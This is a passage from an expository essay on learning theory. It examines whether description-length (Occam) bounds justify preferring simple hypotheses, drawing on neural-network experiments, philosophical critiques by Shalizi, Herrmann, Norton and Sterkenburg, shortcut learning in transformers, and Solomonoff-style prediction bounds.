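The training set had 500 strings, and the ideal networks used as starting points take between 113 and 967 bits to describe. For a loss between 0 and 1, the complexity term would be between 0.29 and 0.82. If the loss were capped at 10 bits per string, the term alone would exceed the lowest achievable loss in every language, so the Occam bound would be useless. The description-length objective still kept the networks close to that lowest loss, which shows that a penalty can work well even when the matching bound is useless.

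The advantage of description length varied by language. When the search could change only the weights, all three penalties kept the test loss within 1.2% of the optimum on the three simplest languages. On a small fragment of English, the test loss was 0.8% above the optimum with description length, 12.7% with L1 and 39.3% with the squared penalty. The networks chosen with L1 or the squared penalty had a training loss below the theoretical optimum on this fragment, so they had overfitted the sample.

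Several features of the design favour description length. Abudy and colleagues report no tuning of λ, and where they give the strength of the L1 and squared penalties, it is 1. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024), an earlier paper from the same line of work, notes that people usually choose λ empirically, so the rival penalties may have performed below their best. The searches also began at or near a correct network, so they tested whether an objective prefers a good solution to its neighbours. A learner that starts from scratch might never reach that solution.

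Minimising description length sometimes selected networks that were too simple. For strings of matched round and square brackets, the search found a network 252 bits shorter than the ideal one. It fit the training data only 9 bits worse, but its test loss was 2% higher. For the English fragment, the chosen network gave some valid strings a probability of zero, which makes its loss infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced these zeros with a tiny probability before calculating the 2% excess.

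Their gradient-descent runs show that a description-length bound can be much looser for one network than for another that behaves almost identically. They started with an ideal network for strings of a's followed by equally many b's and trained it without a penalty. The weights moved slightly and stopped being simple fractions, so the description grew from 274 to 5,524 bits, while the test loss rose only from 0.1% to 0.2% above the optimum. For 500 strings and a loss between 0 and 1, the complexity term would rise from 0.44 to 1.96. Rounding the weights would remove much of this increase, so a result about description length always depends partly on the code used.

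Both parts of the objective matter, whichever code is used. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), minimising only the network's length produced a network with no hidden units or connections, and minimising only the length of the data produced a large network that had learnt accidental patterns.

### Tracking the gap

A complexity term that rises and falls with the gap between true risk and training error can still lead the learner to choose the wrong rule. In the teacher's table, the 64-bin rule has both the larger gap and the larger complexity term, so the term ranks the gaps correctly, but the learner still returns the worse rule because the term is on the wrong scale. The penalty can be justified without the term equalling the gap if the term tracks the gap closely and held-out data is used to set its scale.

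The strongest correlations come from *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, in which Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100. Their measure, the *prequential regret*, is how much longer the block-by-block code described earlier is than the final network's encoding of the labels. On CIFAR-10, its linear correlation with the gap between test and training loss was 0.92.

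The code encodes each block before the network trains on it, so the code length is a sum of losses on unseen examples. Per example,

- regret = average loss on blocks not yet used for training − final training loss
- gap = test loss − final training loss.

The two formulas subtract the same quantity, and each begins with a loss on unseen data. On CIFAR-10 the last block holds about 12% of the images, and the network that encodes it has trained on the other 88%. The high correlation therefore supports held-out evaluation much more than it supports the claim that networks with short descriptions generalise well. Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the expected regret is at least as large as a kind of description length for the trained weights. But even under those conditions, the regret could be large because of the held-out losses while the description is short.

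A correlation over many networks is also a less reliable guide to choosing between two of them. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.68 on CIFAR-10, so regret ordered about 84% of pairs correctly. These pairs include networks that differ greatly in batch size and weight decay, and close competitors are presumably harder to rank. Three CIFAR-100 networks had a negative regret, which can't be an upper limit on any description length. Excessive weight decay had left them with a training accuracy below 25%.

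Regret could help a researcher choose between training recipes, but it can't replace ℓ(h) in a training objective. It is a property of a whole training run, so a learner can't calculate it for an arbitrary setting of the weights.

### Networks trained without a penalty

Fifteen of the CIFAR-100 networks were trained without weight decay or dropout, but with label smoothing and randomly altered images. The Occam bound holds regardless of how the learner found a rule, so a low bound can certify a compressed copy of one of these networks, just as it can for a network trained with a penalty.

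Two teachers who reach the same 8-bin rule have the same bound of 0.204, even if one penalised each bit and the other simply tried 8 bins, so the bound does not show that a penalty was used.

Prada and colleagues make the same point about their own bound, which they state for any training rule. Such a bound can therefore justify confidence in a trained network, but showing that a penalty helped requires comparing the network with the one that training would have produced without it. For networks trained without a penalty, we still need to explain why training found a compressible solution. One proposed explanation is that such solutions fill most of the space of good weights. This is a claim about networks and how they train, and the Occam bound would hold whether or not it is true.

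## Whether the bound is a reason to prefer simple hypotheses

Occam's razor is the old principle that, other things being equal, we should prefer the simpler explanation. When Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues gave their 1987 theorem that name, they wrote that the razor "produces hypotheses that with high probability will be predictive of future observations". The argument from the Occam bound to the razor goes like this:

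- Few rules have short descriptions.
- Because they are few, the bound gives them a smaller margin between training error and true risk.
- A learner should want that margin to be small.
- So a learner should prefer rules with short descriptions.

Few hypotheses have short descriptions, and the bound gives these a smaller margin. Both facts are theorems. Critics dispute whether a short description has much to do with simplicity, and whether a small margin is a reason to believe a rule. Even if the critics are wrong on both points, the conclusion needs a qualification, because a learner that minimised only the margin would return the shortest rule in the language whatever the data. At most, the argument supports a trade-off, where a longer rule is preferable only if it fits the data well enough to offset its larger margin.

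### A one-bit name for any rule

Suppose that before collecting any records the teacher had chosen a code that assigned the codeword 0 to one particular 64-bin rule and put a 1 in front of Nowak's codeword for every other rule. If that 64-bin rule then had a training error of 8%, its bound would be 12.3%, against 20.6% for an 8-bin rule with a training error of 12%. Under Nowak's code, the 8-bin rule has the lower bound, at 20.4% against 29.4% for the 64-bin rule. Both codes satisfy the Kraft condition, and both pairs of bounds are valid.

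In *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David introduce the description-length bound as a formal justification of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg points out that they then correct themselves and conclude that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". They hold that what matters is choosing the language independently of the sample.

The invariance theorem gives a defender limited support because its constant can be hundreds of bits, which is negligible only when descriptions are long. For a 4-bit rule on 1,000 examples, 300 extra bits raise the margin from 0.054 to 0.327. The theorem also doesn't cover the codes people use in practice, such as a fixed number of bits per stored weight, because those are not universal languages.

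Other measures of the simplicity of a single rule have the same weakness. For positive x, the parabola y = x² becomes a straight line, which looks simpler, when the horizontal axis shows x² instead of x. The number of adjustable parameters also depends on the description, because trivially rewriting the rule can add or remove some.

### Few candidates or short ones

Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, accepts the theorem but thinks brevity has nothing to do with why it holds. The proof works because a learner that finds a short rule has searched a small set, and it would work for any other small set of rules.

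Shalizi's example uses rules that nobody would call simple. He lists all possible rules in a standard order and keeps only those whose serial number is m^(m^m) for some prime m no larger than the number of examples. With 1,000 examples there are 168 such primes, and so 168 candidates. If one of them gets every example right, the union bound implies with 95% confidence that its true risk is at most 0.8%. Yet for m = 997, the serial number is so large that the count of its digits is itself about 3,000 digits long.

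One reply is that any small set fixed in advance gives its members short descriptions. Identifying one of 168 candidates by its position in the list takes only 7.4 bits. Shalizi's candidates even have short descriptions in an ordinary programming language, because a brief program with unlimited time and memory can compute a serial number such as 997^(997^997), look up the rule with that number and run it.

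But Shalizi adds that a random set of about the same size would work equally well, and this version of the objection is harder to answer. If the 168 candidates are random programs of 1,000 bits each, almost none of them has a much shorter description in a standard language. A rule that makes no errors on 1,000 examples then has an error bound of 70% if its score is 1,000 bits, but 0.8% if it is scored by its position in the list.

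Any small set of candidates therefore has a language in which their descriptions are short, so the reply is mathematically correct. It preserves the claim that the bound favours short descriptions but removes most of its content, since a rule can have a short description merely because someone put it on a list. Judea Pearl recognised this in 1978, and Sterkenburg quotes his remark that an arbitrary set of equally many rules would have given identical results.

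Shalizi also objects that Occam's razor is about truth, whereas these theorems are about prediction. Someone with little data may predict better with a model they know to be false, because the true one has too many parameters to estimate. Shalizi asks why choosing the simplest theory that fits the evidence leads to the truth better than, say, choosing the one whose statement contains the fewest letter e's. The Occam bound holds for a code built around either preference.

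### An argument for complicated rules

Herrmann (2020) turned this kind of objection into a theorem in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*. The proof by Blumer and colleagues requires the learner to choose from a limited number of rules, and they use the shortest ones. Herrmann uses an equal number of the most complex rules and shows that the learner needs no more examples. Anyone who reads the original theorem as support for simplicity would have to read Herrmann's as support for an "Anti-Occam's Razor".

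There are 2^100 ways to answer yes or no on 100 possible inputs. Suppose we rank these rules by description length in any language, and take the 1,024 shortest as one class and the 1,024 longest as another. Every rule in either class can have a score of 10 bits, so both classes get the same bound. With 95% confidence, a rule from either class that makes no mistakes on 1,000 examples has a true risk of at most 1%.

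Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, defend the original theorem. They argue that the "most complex" rules may not exist, since descriptions in an infinite class have no maximum length. They also reject Herrmann's claim that an Occam algorithm must tacitly assume that some rule on its list resembles the correct one. The algorithm's length limit is never below the length of the correct rule, so the correct rule is always on the list. A learner that doesn't know this length can start with the shortest rules and raise the limit until it includes the correct one, whereas a learner restricted to the longest rules has no comparable way to be sure of reaching it. Shalizi sympathises with much of this reply, but thinks that Anti-Occam algorithms are well defined, though they depend on the representation, as Occam algorithms do.

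Being able to raise the limit is an advantage over a fixed list, but it comes from searching in some order, and any numbering of the rules provides one. A learner could shuffle a list of all the rules, start at the top and still reach the correct rule eventually. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept this, writing that length is convenient because it keeps the early lists small, but that any other discrete quantity with a natural lower limit could replace it. They agree with Herrmann that Occam algorithms give no *epistemic* justification for the razor, meaning a reason to think simple rules are more accurate. They see the algorithms as a practical way to learn when little is known about the problem.

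### Naming the winner afterwards

The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober raised a related puzzle, the *subfamily problem*, in 1994, while discussing a different way of choosing models. Sterkenburg restates it for structural risk minimisation. After seeing the data, we can pick any rule that fits perfectly, such as a high-degree polynomial through every point. If the designer's sequence of classes had included a class containing only this rule, the learner would have returned it without giving up any fit, so the advice to trade fit for simplicity seems empty.

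The bound fails when someone chooses the language after seeing the labels. The puzzle also shows that a score's value as evidence depends on when someone committed to the rule. Suppose a colleague had written down the polynomial a year before the teacher collected the 1,000 records. A fixed rule with a true risk of 1% or more has at most a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting all of them right, so a perfect fit would be strong evidence for the colleague's rule. A teacher who writes down the same polynomial after looking at the records has no such evidence, even though the rule and the data are identical.

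Sterkenburg concludes that the advice must be conditional in the same way. Once a learner has fixed an ordering of classes, it is a good idea to trade fit against position in that ordering. This does not justify a general rule, such as always preferring straight lines to parabolas when they fit equally well.

### From a reliable procedure to one rule

Even with the language fixed in advance, the bound's guarantee applies to the learning procedure, while we want to know whether the particular rule it selected is any good. Sterkenburg describes two ways to justify trusting that rule. The first, in the style of Ronald Fisher, is that either the training error is close to the true risk or something exceptional has happened, and we may reasonably rule out the exceptional. The second, in the style of Jerzy Neyman, is that someone who always acts on the bound will be wrong only a small fraction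 of the time.

A bound that fails in at most 5% of problems can still fail in most of the problems where a rule fits the sample perfectly. Suppose one rule is fixed in advance and tested on 10 examples, so that with δ = 0.05 the margin is 0.39. Suppose also that the rule is always right in 1 problem out of 10,000, and that in all the others the labels are coin tosses, so its true risk is 50%. The bound then fails in about 1% of problems, well within the 5% allowed. But in the coin-toss problems the rule fits all ten labels by luck once in 1,024 times, so lucky perfect fits are about ten times as common as genuine ones. About nine in ten people who see a perfect fit and conclude that the true risk is below 39% are therefore wrong.

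Neyman's argument still works, because the bound holds at least 95% of the time over all the problems. Fisher's argument fails, because here the exceptional event is the more likely explanation. Whether the teacher should believe a particular rule depends on how common good rules are, and the Occam bound was designed to work without that information. If short rules are often right in some field, that is a reason to believe a short rule that fits, but it is a fact about the field rather than a consequence of the bound. Sterkenburg acknowledges this gap and assumes that such guarantees do provide a justification.

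### Does the argument assume a simple world?

In the 1990s, Pedro Domingos distinguished two versions of Occam's razor. The first is to prefer simple rules because simplicity is desirable in itself. The second is to prefer the simpler of two rules with the same training error because it is likely to have a lower true risk. Domingos argued that the second can't hold in general, and Sterkenburg explains that his argument rests on "no free lunch" theorems. Suppose two rules fit the sample equally well but disagree on ten inputs outside it. For every labelling of those inputs that favours the simpler rule, the opposite labelling favours the complex one by the same amount. If all labellings count equally, neither rule has an advantage.

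The no-free-lunch theorem does not contradict the Occam bound. If labels were arbitrary, short rules would almost never fit a large sample, so the bound would almost never guarantee a low error. One can object that counting all labellings equally assumes that the labels we have seen tell us nothing about the rest, in which case nobody could learn anything. But saying which labellings are more likely requires a claim about the world, and the theorem doesn't supply one. Domingos made the same point about the bounds themselves. They show that if we choose a small set of rules in advance and one of them fits the sample, it will probably fit new data too, but they don't determine which small set we should choose.

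*Simple Models in Complex Worlds* (Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco, 2022) examines this dependence on the world by comparing two learners, each given a simple class and a complex class of hypotheses. One minimises training error over both classes together, and the other uses structural risk minimisation, which favours the simple class. The paper derives upper bounds on the number of examples each learner needs to settle on the class that contains the true rule. The bound for the learner that favours simplicity is lower if the true rule is simple and higher if it is complex. Sterkenburg notes that upper bounds don't determine which learner needs fewer examples, but accepts that the guarantee depends on how well the ordering matches the problem.

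The philosopher John Norton goes furthest, arguing that background facts alone justify inductive inferences and that talk of simplicity stands in for those facts. Someone fitting a curve has to assume a model of the errors, a language for describing the curves and an order in which to try them. Short descriptions can lead to the truth only if the language is "chosen so that the truths correspond to simple assertions", and the order is useful only if the curves tried first correspond to stronger or more probable processes. If Norton is right, the argument from the bound is circular, because it supports preferring short rules only where we have already assumed that short rules do well.

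### Sterkenburg's defence

Sterkenburg's *The Core Argument* (2025) accepts that the length of an individual rule depends on the language and that no learning method is justified for every problem, but it attributes simplicity to classes of rules instead. It measures the simplicity of a class by its *capacity*, here the VC dimension, which does not depend on how the individual rules are described. The VC dimension also need not match the number of parameters, since the curves sin(αx) have a single parameter α but an infinite VC dimension.

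The argument then has a *means-ends* form. Minimising training error alone comes with a guarantee for every distribution only if the class has a finite VC dimension, and a smaller VC dimension gives a stronger guarantee. Anyone who wants the guarantee therefore has a reason to keep the class simple. Taken to the extreme, this reason would favour a class with only one rule, which leaves nothing to learn, so prior knowledge has to provide a reason for a larger class. Sterkenburg doesn't consider this reliance on prior knowledge a defect, because inquiry always starts from existing beliefs, and a theory of learning can help us proceed from them even though it can't prove them.

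This defence applies less directly to description length than it seems to. A class containing a single rule has VC dimension zero however long the rule is, so capacity can't rank individual rules. If each rule forms its own subclass, as in the Occam bound, the ranking depends only on the weights. Sterkenburg treats that case as an extreme use of weights to express a preference among rules.

However, the score does limit the capacity of a group of rules. At most 2^k rules have a score of k bits or less, so together they have a VC dimension of at most k. The link is especially close in the binned code, where rules with k bins have a VC dimension of exactly k and a score of 2k bits. Half of those bits match the VC dimension, and the other half state k. But the limit of 2^k rules holds in every language, including one in which complicated rules have the short codewords.

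### Much to gain and little to lose

Norton objected that an ordering is good only if it matches the facts. Sterkenburg (2026) answers with Peter Grünwald's remark that choosing simple models for small samples is a strategy, which can be "clever" or "stupid" but not true or false. Sterkenburg argues that this strategy is clever even for someone who doesn't assume that the truth is simple.

One reason is *luckiness*, an idea from work by Grünwald and Steven de Rooij. Consider 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. A learner can minimise training error over the largest class, or it can use structural risk minimisation with equal weights. Up to a common constant, with δ = 0.05, the margin in the first case is

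√( (100 + ln 20) / n ).

In the second case, if the best rule belongs to the class with VC dimension d, it is

√( (d + ln 100 + ln 20) / n ).

Structural risk minimisation reduces the margin by 44% if the best rule is in the class with d = 25, and widens it by 2% if the best rule appears only in the largest class. The margin is narrower for all classes up to d = 95, so adopting the ordering can narrow the margin by much more than it can widen it.

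Sterkenburg sees a problem with relying on this alone. A learner usually turns to structural risk minimisation because the bound for the largest class is too loose to be useful, so a bound that is only 2% worse is no use to an unlucky learner either.

The other reason is that the learner finds out how far to trust its training error. If it returns a rule from an early class, the margin is small. A low training error is then a reason to use the rule, while a high one indicates that the rule is bad and that the designer should start again with different classes. If the rule comes from a late class, the margin is wide, but the class's late position suggests that the ordering was a poor match for the problem. Sterkenburg calls this last inference somewhat informal, because a precise version would need assumptions about which distributions are possible.

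This answers the charge of circularity for regularisation in general, since the reasons hold even if the ordering turns out to be wrong. They give much less guidance on which ordering to use. The innermost class could consist entirely of complicated rules, and a learner would have the same gains if one of them were right and the same small loss if none were.

### What minimising the training error cannot do

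The means-ends argument also requires that a learner can't get the guarantee without trading training error against complexity. Sterkenburg supports this with a theorem about *nonuniform learnability*, which a learner has if the number of examples it needs to come close to a given rule may depend on that rule but not on the distribution. Structural risk minimisation has this property, by its oracle inequality. Sterkenburg proves that plain minimisation of training error lacks it for any class with infinite VC dimension, such as the class of all binned classifiers.

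The proof builds a hard problem for each sample size n. It uses a rule h° and 2n equally likely inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Each label agrees with h° two times out of three, so h° has a true risk of one third, and no rule does better. When n is large, about 61% of the n draws are inputs that occur only once in the sample. On these inputs the learner copies the one observed label, which disagrees with h° a third of the time. Where they disagree, the learner's error rate is two thirds instead of one third.

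With cautious estimates, Sterkenburg shows that the learner's true risk exceeds that of h° by at least 1/48 with probability greater than 1/45. On average, the excess from these inputs alone is more than 3 percentage points. For any larger sample there is another such problem, so no fixed number of examples is enough to come close to h° on every distribution.

The theorem rules out one alternative to trading fit for simplicity, but Sterkenburg admits that the formal results don't rule out all others. Sterkenburg finds it hard to imagine a method with the same guarantees that doesn't make this trade, but suggests that cross-validation may be one. If so, the conclusion might have to be weakened to the claim that learners should proceed as if they were making the trade.

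Held-out selection, which is close to cross-validation, seems to work without a complexity penalty. By the theorem of Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, it does almost as well as structural risk minimisation trained on slightly fewer examples, so it inherits a version of the oracle inequality. Its margin also shows how far to trust the chosen rule. The argument for preferring simple hypotheses clearly survives only in the weaker claim that training error alone is not enough with a rich class.

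Sterkenburg leaves open whether the trade-off matters as much in practice as the classical theory implies. Very large networks trained without explicit regularisation often do well, which suggests that it may matter less.

### When the shortest rule is a shortcut

Every guarantee so far assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. If they don't, preferring short rules can be harmful. In their work on recursive language models, Yang and colleagues define a *shortcut* as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on all the training inputs but has a shorter description. If a shortcut exists, a learner that returns the shortest consistent rule will never return the intended one.

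For example, suppose a learner should accept strings that consist of some zeros followed by equally many ones, and the training data contains all 31 strings of up to four symbols. Of these, only 01 and 0011 are correct. A rule that accepts only these two strings makes no training errors and may be shorter than one that compares the two halves, but it rejects every longer correct string, such as 000111. The Occam bound still holds for this rule on short strings, and if the rule is shorter, its bound on the error is smaller than the intended rule's.

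Yang and colleagues also prove a result about models that read a long written-out computation to solve one subproblem in it. Suppose the correct answer depends only on the subproblem, but some rule that reads the full text fits the training data and is shorter than any rule that fits it from the subproblem alone. Then the shorter rule must answer some training subproblem wrongly when given that subproblem by itself. Otherwise it would fit the training data from the subproblems alone, and so could not be shorter than every rule that does.

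In the experiments mentioned in the first section, small transformers evaluated nested arithmetic expressions modulo 10, reading either the full trace of the computation or only the current subproblem. The training traces had at most 595 tokens, and on new traces up to that length both models were right at least 99.6% of the time. On longer traces the results were:

| Trace length, relative to the training limit | Full trace | Current subproblem only |
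|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

With ten possible answers, an accuracy near 10% is what guessing would give.

To find out what the failing model had learnt, the researchers planted six different shortcuts in the training data, such as an intermediate value that always equalled the final answer. When they broke the link at test time, the full-trace model's accuracy fell to 0.3–14.7%, and 70–99% of its answers matched the planted shortcut. The model that saw only the current subproblem scored 86–99.7%.

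These models learnt by gradient descent, and nobody measured the description length of the rules they found. The experiments therefore show that models take shortcuts, but not that they do so because the shortcuts have shorter descriptions. The remedy also supports Norton's view, because it relied on a background fact about the task. The researchers knew which part of the text mattered and hid the rest.

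### A bound without a shared distribution

Some guarantees also drop the assumption of a shared distribution. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) adapts one from Solomonoff induction, which predicts by a weighted vote of all computer programs. In Bushnaq's version, the learner gives equal initial weight to every program of some fixed length, say 1,000 bits. Simple programs still count for more. If the first 300 bits determine what a program does, the remaining 700 can be anything, so 2^700 of the programs behave identically. After each prediction, the learner sees the correct label and increases the weights of the programs that gave that label a high probability.

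Suppose a program with a description of K bits generates the labels. Programs that behave like it together have at least 2^(−K) of the initial weight, so the learner assigns any sequence of labels at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the generating program assigns it. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's expected total loss is at most K bits more than the loss due to randomness in the labels. If there is no randomness, the learner can assign the correct label a probability below 1/2 at most K times, because each such prediction loses more than 1 bit. This holds for any number of predictions and any source of inputs, even one that changes partway through.

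The guarantee does not prevent shortcuts. If the rule that accepts only 01 and 0011 is 100 bits shorter than the intended rule, then after training on short strings it has about 2^100 times the intended rule's weight. On the first longer correct string, a learner choosing between these two rules would be almost certain of the wrong answer and lose about 100 bits, then drop the shortcut after seeing the correct label. A model that stops learning after training never makes this correction, so the bound on total loss doesn't limit its errors on longer strings.

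The vote is also essential. Suppose there are 1,024 rules with a score of 10 bits each. Each rule k from 1 to 1,023 outputs yes only on input k, and the last rule, which is correct, always outputs no. If the inputs arrive in order, a learner that always uses the first rule on the list that fits the data so far is wrong 1,023 times. The vote always gives the correct answer at least half the weight, and its total loss is exactly 10 bits. Training with a penalty returns a single rule, so the vote's guarantee doesn't carry over to it.

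Bushnaq derives a similar bound for a Bayesian learner over neural networks. It replaces K with the number of bits needed to pick out, from all settings of the weights, those whose predictions closely match a good network's on every input the learner might meet. Theories that assume a shared distribution require a match only on average. Bushnaq leaves open how to estimate the number of bits for real networks. It is also open whether any kind of network favours functions in the way that a programming language does, and Bushnaq doubts that networks in general do.

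The bound no longer assumes a shared distribution, but it is useful only if a short program generates the labels, or at least predicts them well. If the shortest such program is as long as the list of labels, the bound allows the learner to be wrong every time. Relying on a short program is an explicit assumption that the world is simple, of the kind Norton says every such argument needs. Bushnaq observes that people can predict many things in the world quite well with a feasible amount of computation, and adds, "Why that is, I don't know."
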